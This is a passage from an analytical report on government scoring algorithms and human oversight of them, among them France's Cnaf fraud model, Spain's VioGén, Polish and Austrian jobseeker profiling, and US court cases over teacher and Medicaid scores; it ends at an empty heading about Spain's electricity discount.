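None of this explains why Cnaf chose €600 over six months as its target. The equivalent fund for farmers and farm workers considers a family's payments irregular if the overpayment exceeds €200. A higher threshold spares people with small errors, but it also directs attention to households whose benefits are large enough to be wrong by that much, and those households will often be poor. Cnaf could recalculate the scores with several thresholds and see how the mix of groups with the highest scores changes.

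Cnaf also excludes sensitive variables such as sex and nationality from the model, and cites this as evidence against direct discrimination. Two households that differ only in nationality therefore get the same score. But the exclusion can't prevent indirect effects, because other variables may stand in for the missing ones. Most single parents are women, for instance, and the applicants argue that targeting single parents is direct discrimination by sex. To test for such effects, Cnaf would have to add sex and nationality to the data after scoring and compare error rates between groups.

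### What publishing the code changed

On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the source code of its new model, including the coefficients. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court five days later, without mentioning the publication. La Quadrature du Net then asked for the 2018 version, which was in use when Cnaf refused to stop the scoring. The Défenseur des droits reported that Cnaf had made the variables of both versions public by April.

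Anyone can use the code to run test cases through the model, but the French public cannot find out how often a high score is wrong because it does not have the results of the checks. The Swedish journalists had the results of checks but not the model.

In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed the discrimination. In its April 2026 report on several benefit agencies, the Défenseur des droits does not dispute that they may check claims. It sees an advantage in scoring tools, since a well-documented model can reveal choices about whom to check that would otherwise remain implicit. But it warns that too much targeting leads to too many checks on certain groups. It calls the justification for the differences in treatment approximate and the evaluation of the effects on people deficient.

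At a meeting in November 2025, experts advising Cnaf's ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe had urged public bodies since 2017 to abandon targeting models of this kind, which would mean checking people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. A debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, according to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025).

The case, number 498440, was still pending in early 2026, and the applicants expected a hearing in the spring. They also claim that the score is a solely automated decision under the GDPR, and want the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice so that the answer applies across the EU. Withdrawal ended the dispute in Sweden, but replacing the 2018 model may not end this one, because the applicants have asked the court, if it rejects their main claim, to judge the system as it stands on the day of the ruling, including the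 new model.

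## Finding out whether officials decide or follow the score

People at the French benefits fund carry out the checks, but a 2023 judgment about a German credit agency has made the applicants' claim about solely automated decisions much stronger. After that judgment, an agency can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an official sign off on each case. It has to find out what the official contributes.

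### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The obvious target is a system that decides with nobody involved, like the one Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud. The German credit agency SCHUFA was a less obvious target, because it calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the result to a bank, which decides whether to lend.

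A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score could itself be a decision. In December 2023 the Court answered that it is, if the bank draws strongly on the score. According to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in nearly all cases. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to the applicant, and the bank generally could not. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) quoted this reasoning at length and applied it to a public employment service.

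A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law permits the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. The third exception usually matters most for a public agency. The safeguards include sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors, and the person's right to reach a human and contest the result.

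The Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which an official's reliance on a score becomes too strong. Fully automated decisions are easy to judge. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied Article 22 to the credit agency KSV1870 after an energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer because of a score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. It is much harder to judge an official who sees a score, talks to the person and then agrees with the score. NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German lawyer's slides on AI in public administration, warns that it takes agencies great effort to prove they are effectively countering automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer suggests.

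### Why the override rate settles little

Disputes about such systems often focus on the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the tool's output. It is not safe to infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or independent judgement from a high one.

Suppose a tool gives a yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Officials change 50 results, so the override rate is 5%.

| Invented example: which results officials change | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
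|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong and right ones equally often | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 picked at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

In the last row, one in ten of the results that officials changed was wrong to begin with, the same share as in the whole caseload. The officials therefore correct about five errors and create 45. In yes-or-no cases, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Canadian prison staff changed 30% of security ratings, a high rate, and their changes widened the gap between Indigenous prisoners and others.

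To find out which row describes its office, the agency could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample must include results that officials left alone, about 5% of which are wrong in the first row and 10% in the last. The sample also has to be fairly large. If reviewers checked all 50 changes and found 30 of them right, the officials' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the agency still could not say whether overriding the score helps.

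Other records are easier to collect. The software can log how long an official has a case open before accepting the result, and a few seconds is too short to consider it. The agency can also list what officials learn about a case beyond the tool's inputs. An official who sees only those inputs has little basis for disagreeing with the score, but interviewing the person may provide much more.

Agencies should also check whether disagreeing with the score means more work or risk for officials than accepting it. If officials must write down a reason only when they depart from the score, accepting it saves them work. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that difference, though busy staff may start pasting in the same sentence. How managers respond to mistakes can have a stronger effect than the paperwork. If officials get into trouble for wrongly overriding a score but not for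 following a wrong one, most will learn to follow it.

### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police judge whether a woman who reports a violent partner or former partner is in danger of another attack. An officer interviews her, checks police databases and other evidence, and marks each item on a form as present or not present. The form had 39 items in one version and 35 in a later one. The items cover the severity of earlier assaults, the aggressor's behaviour (such as jealousy or drug use) and the woman's situation (such as pregnancy or economic dependence).

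The software gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the weights. Until 2025 the total placed the woman at one of five risk levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a killing and can raise the level automatically, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The ministry has not disclosed either formula.

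The level largely determines the protection a woman gets. At the lower levels, police mainly make follow-up calls or discreet checks. Women at higher levels can get patrols near their home and a place in a shelter, and police track the aggressor's movements. At the extreme level, police may guard a woman around the clock. Police repeat the assessment from time to time and send the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges on the case.

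### What the 95% figure measures

Police accept VioGén's result about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times for an investigation that The Star carried in 2024. AlgorithmWatch had already traced the same percentage to a 2014 study. The second calculation came five years later, so the study can't show how officers treat the newer scores.

*The External Audit of the VioGen System*, by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes from the figure that an algorithm is making the decision. This may be true in many police stations, but the figure alone does not prove it. In most cases, officers might have chosen the same level without the software. They also fill in the form themselves, so an officer who believes a woman is in danger may answer a doubtful item in the way that raises her score, and the system will not record an override. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both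 describe a power to raise the level but not one to lower it. If officers cannot lower a level, the override rate does not show how often they thought a score was too high.

Individual cases give better evidence of deference and show that it can extend beyond the police. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk at the lowest level. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge could have been an independent check on the score but treated it as evidence. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her.

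Lobna Hemid got a restraining order in 2022, after VioGén rated her risk as low. When her husband ignored the order, her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that the police never interviewed them. Her score might have been different if the police had used the form better or had time to interview the neighbours.

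Spanish police unions say that there are too few trained officers and that in some places one officer handles the cases of more than 100 victims. An officer with that many cases has little time to question the scores, even when instructed to.

### What the killings show

Between 2007 and the investigation in 2024, current or former partners killed 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The Interior Ministry declined to disclose their scores. Reporters found the scores of 98 women in judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of them, or 56%, had been at one of the two lowest levels.

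More than half of these women were therefore in the groups that got the least protection. But those groups also made up 83% of active cases in 2024. If the caseload looked similar in earlier years, women at medium risk or above were almost four times as likely to be killed as women at the lower levels, and the score would have had some value even for predicting killings. The true difference in danger could be larger, because the women with higher scores had more protection.

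The evidence for individual years is weaker. A leaked document from Spain's judicial council showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had been at the lowest risk levels. With 83% of cases at those levels, one would expect 12 or 13 even if the score did not predict killings, and fifteen cases are too few to show whether it did.

The killings also don't show how many deaths more overrides would have prevented. To estimate that, someone would have to read the files of many women with low scores, most of whom were not killed, and check whether the warning signs in the fatal cases were rare. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed were killed. A tool that flagged 5% of the women assessed, including half of those killed, would flag about 330 women for each killing it caught. That might be worthwhile if the protection is good, but police would need the staff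 to provide it.

The ministry makes much the same point about rarity in its defence. It adds that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. The ministry also calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women, and says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the score from that of the patrols or of changes in who goes to the police. About 14% of the women scored as low risk reported further harm, as did 8% of those at the lowest level.

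In 2017 a team led by Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, found that the system predicted new violence with an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. At the lower end, VioGén would rank people slightly less accurately than Canada's prison scale does. Eticas notes that people involved in developing VioGén have carried out most of the studies on it.

Eticas says that since 2018 it has repeatedly offered the government a free and confidential audit from the inside. Officials welcomed the offer but did not act on it. Eticas then studied VioGén from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors. More than 80% of the women they interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% had been told their score. A confidential audit with access to police records could have settled several of the questions above, including how often officers raise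 the level today and what happens to the women afterwards, without making the formula public.

### The 2025 redesign

In January 2025 the government announced a new version, VioGén 2, with new rules for the police. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The old platform's managers had concluded in 2023 that they could not modify it further.

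The lowest risk level, "unappreciated", no longer exists, which could affect many women. In February 2025, 791 of the 1,956 active cases in the region of Navarre were still at that level, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. Calling these cases "low" will help if police then do more for the women. The new rules also slow down reassessments for the women at greatest risk, so that their level does not fall too quickly.

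The software has new risk indicators and draws on more databases, including those of the prisons and courts. That should make the scores more accurate. It also means officers will less often have information that the software lacks, so they may have less reason to disagree with a score. Most of what they can still add will come from talking to the woman and the people around her. The ministry's announcement describes no requirement to record why an officer accepted a score. Eticas had in effect recommended one by asking for a written professional opinion beside each score.

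### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

Poland began scoring unemployed people in 2014. Clerks at almost 350 local job centres interviewed them and entered their answers in a computer, which combined the answers with their registration data. There were 24 questions in all. The software gave up to eight points for an answer or a combination of answers and used the totals to recommend one of three profiles for each person.

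Profile I was for people likely to find a job with little help. Most of the support, such as training and subsidised jobs, went to people in profile II. Those in profile III were supposed to have serious difficulties, such as disability or addiction, and in practice the job centres had little to offer them. Someone placed in the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training course.

Clerks had to justify choosing a different profile, but not accepting the computer's recommendation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early on, clerks changed just under one result in 100. It says they made so few changes mostly because they lacked time to think about each case, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors. Even later, the share of results they changed stayed below 4%.

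Some clerks avoided overrides by adjusting the answers until the computer gave the profile they wanted. A job centre could therefore have a very low override rate even though its clerks often decided for themselves. Practice varied widely between offices. To find out how a particular job centre worked, an auditor would have had to compare the recorded answers with what jobseekers had told the clerks.

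The clerks had good reason to doubt the recommendations. By law, the profile was supposed to match a person's needs, but the labour ministry had tuned the formula on pilot data so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. The profile therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its money, and a clerk who accepted it was applying that division without knowing it. The actual split did not match the targets either. Official statistics put only 2% to 5% of people in profile I and around 30% in profile III.

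Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined the profiling as part of a wider review of the job centres and found it ineffective and capable of discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Clerks in these offices almost never overrode its results, but clearly not because they had confidence in it.

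Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the profiling could use. The government had specified this by regulation instead. The Tribunal could have ruled the same way however often clerks changed the profiles. The government could have passed a better statute and kept the profiling, but after years of criticism it chose to abolish it by December 2019.

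### Austria's model and the right to disagree

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a similar system in 2016. Its model estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. The inputs included age, gender, education, health problems, care duties and career history. The system then classified the person's chances on the labour market as high, medium or low. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, explain that the AMS wanted to concentrate its help on the middle group, where it expected to make the most difference.

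The AMS tested the model from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for all counsellors on 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. Only internal guidelines gave counsellors the final say. The authority thought that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that some counsellors might rely on the model alone.

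A federal court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, and that whether counsellors routinely copied the result was outside the scope of the case. In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because of the SCHUFA ruling. It reasoned that even if training and guidelines kept counsellors from relying solely on the model, the model could still determine the outcome. The court could not determine whether Article 22 applied because the lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered or how much weight these carried.

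The Austrian ruling went a little further than SCHUFA, where one company produced the score and another used it. The AMS did both, so it could have explained the score to jobseekers itself. The judges still asked how much the score influenced the decision, as in SCHUFA, so the ruling is relevant to any agency that scores people and then decides about them.

When the case returned to the federal court, the court examined how counsellors were to use the model and ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system was lawful. It found the counsellors' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", as quoted by PPC Land. The table lists the safeguards the court relied on and figures an agency could collect to check whether each one works.

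| Safeguard in the Austrian system | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|
| A personal interview before every assessment | Length of the interview and changes made after it |
| Power, and sometimes a duty, to depart from the calculated value | Whether changed values predict employment better than the originals |
| Training on what the model ignores, such as motivation, debts and housing | How often case notes mention these things |
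| An explanation of each result, and a specialist in each regional office to check doubtful ones | Number of queries and corrections |
| Corrections that the software cannot overwrite | A simple technical test |
| Monitoring for counsellors who accept results routinely | Changes per counsellor and what managers did about unusual patterns |
| A complaints officer in each office and a record of jobseekers' disagreements | How many disagreements led to a change |

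Formally, Austrian counsellors were "authorized or even obliged" to disagree with the result in individual cases, while Polish clerks worried about what their supervisors would say. The stakes were also somewhat lower in Austria, because people with low chances kept access to 90% to 95% of support measures. But they lost access to expensive specialised training, which might have been the most useful measure for some of them.

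But the AMS never used the system nationally, so the court had no record of how thousands of counsellors behaved with it under normal pressure. The court found no indication that they would let the model decide against clear instructions. The Polish system also left the final choice to clerks, and anyone reading only its rules might have expected them to exercise real judgment. An Austrian counsellor with too many appointments could also have ended up following the score. The monitoring was the best protection against this, if managers acted on what it showed.

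The court's ruling in favour of the AMS came too late to save the project. The AMS had to delete all the data and development work in autumn 2020 and lost about €2.5 million it had invested, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the agency would not revive the model and that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression calculations. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

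### What experiments say about deference

In the Austrian case, the data protection authority cited expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their own discretion. Experimental results are more mixed.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They gave people equivalent advice and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily if it fitted a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits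 scandal. The scandal may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

These results are evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms more than human experts, but they don't show that officials resist bad advice. People could follow both equally often and still trust both too much.

The point at which officials see a score seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. Ujué Agudo told The New York Times that people using systems like VioGén should state their decision before they see the AI's assessment. A police officer would choose a risk level after the interview and only then open the score. This would add perhaps a minute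 per case and leave a record of how often the score changed the officer's mind.

Both of these studies used invented cases, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a real tool on real decisions. In about 1,900 criminal cases, they randomly chose whether the judge would see a risk score before deciding on bail. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a study of data from the same trial, found that the score's recommendations did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate, and that relying on the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. A judge has more independence and status than a Polish clerk, so these results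 may not apply in a job centre.

An agency can run the same kind of test on its own staff. It could give officials 500 closed cases with the score and 500 similar ones without it. If officials agree with the tool in 95% of cases when they see the score and in 93% when they don't, the score hardly influences them. If the second figure is 70%, the score influences them a great deal, and the agency should check whether it makes their decisions better or worse. Closed cases are safer than live ones, especially in police work, because nobody loses protection during the test. But officials know that nothing depends on their answers, so they may take more time over each file than they would on a busy afternoon. The test could therefore underestimate how often they defer to the score.

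## Giving people reasons they can check and contest

Officials who question a score can catch some of its mistakes, but the person scored can catch others because she often knows things that officials don't, such as whether a form lists the right illnesses. To do so, she has to know what to look for. Teachers in Houston and disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas had to go to court to learn how agencies had arrived at scores that affected their jobs and their care.

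### Four parts of an explanation

To explain a decision fully, an agency discloses that it used a score, lists the inputs, states the rule or weights, and provides enough material to recalculate the result. Each part can expose errors that the others do not.

In Idaho, Medicaid, the public health programme for Americans on low incomes, pays for disabled people to get care at home instead of in an institution. Software set their care budgets using a fairly simple formula. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the software calculated the 2011–12 budget of a woman called K.C. in the court papers. It started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments.

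| What K.C. receives | Errors she could find |
|---|---|
| Notice that a formula set her budget | The state had no legal basis for using the formula on her |
| The inputs | The assessor entered the wrong living situation |
| The rule or weights | The formula ignores one of her illnesses, or the deduction for age is unlawful |
| Enough to recalculate the budget | The software added wrongly or used an outdated table |

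An agency can easily give a person notice and the inputs to her score, since it has both on file. Letting her recalculate the score can be much harder, because for some scores she would also need data about thousands of other people.

### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), made by the software company SAS. Value-added models try to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, explains that EVAAS broadly compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, to produce an index. Teachers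 with an index of 2 or more were rated "well above" average and those with an index below −2 "well below", with three categories in between.

Suppose a teacher's pupils fall three points short of the expected growth. With a standard error of 1.6, her index is −1.88, which puts her in the second-lowest category, but with a standard error of 1.4 it is −2.14, which puts her in the lowest. Even if all teachers were equally good and SAS made no mistakes, about 23 in every 1,000 would score below −2 by chance, assuming the index followed a bell curve. Education Week (2017) also reports that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English at risk of lower scores.

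Pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, whom it defined by their EVAAS scores. Principals were judged partly on whether the district met this goal. The district never came close to meeting it, but between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

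SAS treated its source code and other details of the method as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, showing the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. A teacher could therefore notice if the list included a pupil she had never taught, but she could not check the calculation.

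The district couldn't check the scores either. It admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores it received and paid nobody else to do so. It also conceded that mistakes could occur and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert tried and failed to do so, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

If someone did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It told teachers that changing one person's information meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's reports. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". He may have overestimated the effect on other teachers. In a simple comparison of averages, correcting a 50-point error for one pupil would move a teacher's average by two points in a class of 25, but an average over 100,000 pupils by only 0.0005 points, so her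 colleagues' results would hardly change.

### Why one of the teachers' claims survived

The Houston Federation of Teachers and individual teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Most of these teachers' jobs counted as property. The district asked the court to reject all their claims without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected most of them but allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go ahead.

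Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers the government had dismissed over drug tests. The laboratory samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court ruled that this was unfair, even though the controllers knew how the laboratory generally worked and could question its director. Smith thought teachers also needed a chance to test their scores.

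The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle anyone to reproduce a score to the last decimal point. Smith replied that a difference of 0.01 could change a teacher's rating. The district also argued that the score was only one factor for a hearing officer to consider. Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number that the school board used to define an ineffective teacher.

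Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. The teachers also argued that the scores were a poor measure of teaching, but they lost on that point. The district needed only a rational connection between the scores and its aim of employing effective teachers, and Smith wrote that governments may use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.

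Two other claims failed. The teachers said the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, but Smith held that they knew roughly what it measured and that they could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers also said the district pressed supervisors to match their ratings of classroom teaching to the EVAAS scores. The district denied this, and Smith did not think the allegation amounted to a violation of equal protection. If the allegation was true, though, the ratings were partly based on the scores when they should have been independent of them.

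The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release republished by Ravitch (2017). The settlement does not stop the district from dismissing teachers over scores they can check. The district also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, the national teachers' union AFT reported. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

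### What Idaho's care budgets rested on

Idaho's health department cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42% and described its methods as "secrets", according to the complaint published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group that represented them. The programme covered about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor interviewed each person with a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes on a six-page form about needs such as help with eating. Software turned each answer into a dollar amount, and the participant had to plan a year's care within the total.

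The lawsuit revealed how the department had built the formula. The department started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and used 733, about a fifth. Staff threw out about 1,300 records as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and others had incomplete or unbelievable information, such as a $24 million budget for one participant.

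The department argued that 733 records were still enough for valid statistics. That might have been true if the records had been lost at random, but one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because of a change in record-keeping there. The formula could therefore have fitted that region's residents poorly.

The department estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which would be 360 to 540 people, but it had never counted them. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that doesn't help someone whose budget is too small. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62% of the ones they reviewed. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to ask, so the rate for all budgets would have been lower. The department ended these reviews anyway. A manager testified that the department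 had always meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. Houston's teachers did not win a similar ruling when they challenged the quality of their scores. One reason is probably that the Idaho plaintiffs could cite the data the department had discarded and its own estimate of how often the formula failed.

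### An explanation someone can use

Winmill also rejected three versions of the letter that told people their new budget. An appeals court had agreed with him in 2015 that the letter must say why a budget had fallen. In the third version, assessors could tick a box saying they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. A man whose budget fell because somebody said he had learned to dress himself might never find out who had said so.

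Some of the inputs came from a test booklet, in which a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. These inputs were hard to check because participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared a substantial loss if people copied its work or learned to give the answers that scored best. Winmill weighed these concerns against the risk of wrongful cuts and decided that participants must be able to use the relevant pages. He suggested a confidentiality order and disclosure of the scoring pages only.

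The right to appeal did little to help many participants. Officials could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", which neither the law nor the department had defined, and hearing officers had no power to change a budget. In 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the letter. Winmill ordered the department to plan how to find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also ordered plans for defining "health and safety" and for improving and testing the formula.

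The parties had separately agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the department's budget methods. Replacing the formula took far longer than explaining it. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair new system in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### The illnesses that Arkansas's software missed

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid received. After that, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers challenged the system. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, was to drop from 46 hours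 a week to 35, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) write in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that Ledgerwood's condition had not changed and that his family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home.

A nurse manager told the court that 53% of 2,643 reassessments in early 2016 had left people's hours unchanged or raised them, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2016). The other 47%, about 1,240 people, lost hours. Legal Aid appears to have reached its figure of about 4,000 by applying the same percentage to the whole programme. Neither number measures how many cuts were mistakes, since a fairer way of allocating care would also take hours from some people.

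According to Legal Aid, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula that produced the cuts and knew nobody in the department who could explain it. The department had set the number of hours for each group itself but admitted it had lost the data behind those numbers.

At a federal trial in October 2016, the method's founder, Brant Fries, calculated a client's result and got a different answer than the department's software did. The Markup (2020) reports that the lawyers also discovered that the supplier had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Fries disputed that the diabetes omission was an error, because the supplier had used an existing version of the formula that New York also used. The supplier admitted the mistake about cerebral palsy.

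A list of inputs would not have exposed either problem. A man with cerebral palsy could have checked his form, found the diagnosis correctly recorded and concluded that the result was correct. He would have needed the rule to see how his diagnosis should count, and a recalculation to see that the software had counted it wrongly.

### Winning on notice and getting the same formula back

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the department had not properly explained the cut to Jacobs, but she lost on her claim that the programme lacked clear standards. The department could therefore keep the formula if its letters explained cuts better.

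In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about the formula before adopting it. They said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled in May 2018 that the public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change, and barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule.

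The department could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. A federal Medicaid official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then issued an emergency rule with the same formula. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court found the emergency rule valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). State legislators reviewed the rules in September 2018 and let them through, although a committee chairman said that this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

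The lawsuits had exposed the errors and forced a public debate, but a ruling about notice could not make the department improve the formula. Idaho's ruling did cover the formula, yet people there were still waiting for a fair replacement eight years later. In Arkansas, disputes about explanations continued. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed three people to sue state officials over inadequate notices and appeals, according to Health Law Weekly's *Eighth Circuit Allows Medicaid Beneficiaries’ Action Against Arkansas Officials over Benefit Reductions* (2022). The state later agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a suit by three people over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

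### A secret score with warnings attached

Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had considered a score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending also used in California's prisons, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis could check his answers and his criminal record, but the supplier would not reveal how it weighted them. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to carry a warning that the weighting was secret, that no study had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that there were doubts about how it classified minority offenders.

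A judge can learn from such a warning to be careful, but not whether the score is too high or too low. The ruling also depends on judges being able to give a score limited weight. They may be able to, but a court can't confirm that they did just by reading a judge's statement that other factors supported the sentence. Houston's district made a similar argument about its hearing officers, which failed largely because the district's own policies made the score so important.

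### The model a Dutch court could not examine

The Dutch state lost a court case over its SyRI system partly because it had kept the system's workings secret. SyRI combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. People did not automatically learn that SyRI had flagged them. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

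The organisations that challenged SyRI in court feared that it used self-learning methods to build profiles of people, while the government described much simpler software. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said it could not tell who was right, because the government had not provided information that the judges could verify. It ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law had too few safeguards for such a serious intrusion. The judges saw a risk of discrimination but did not find that the model had discriminated. The government did not appeal.

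### The error in Spain's electricity discount

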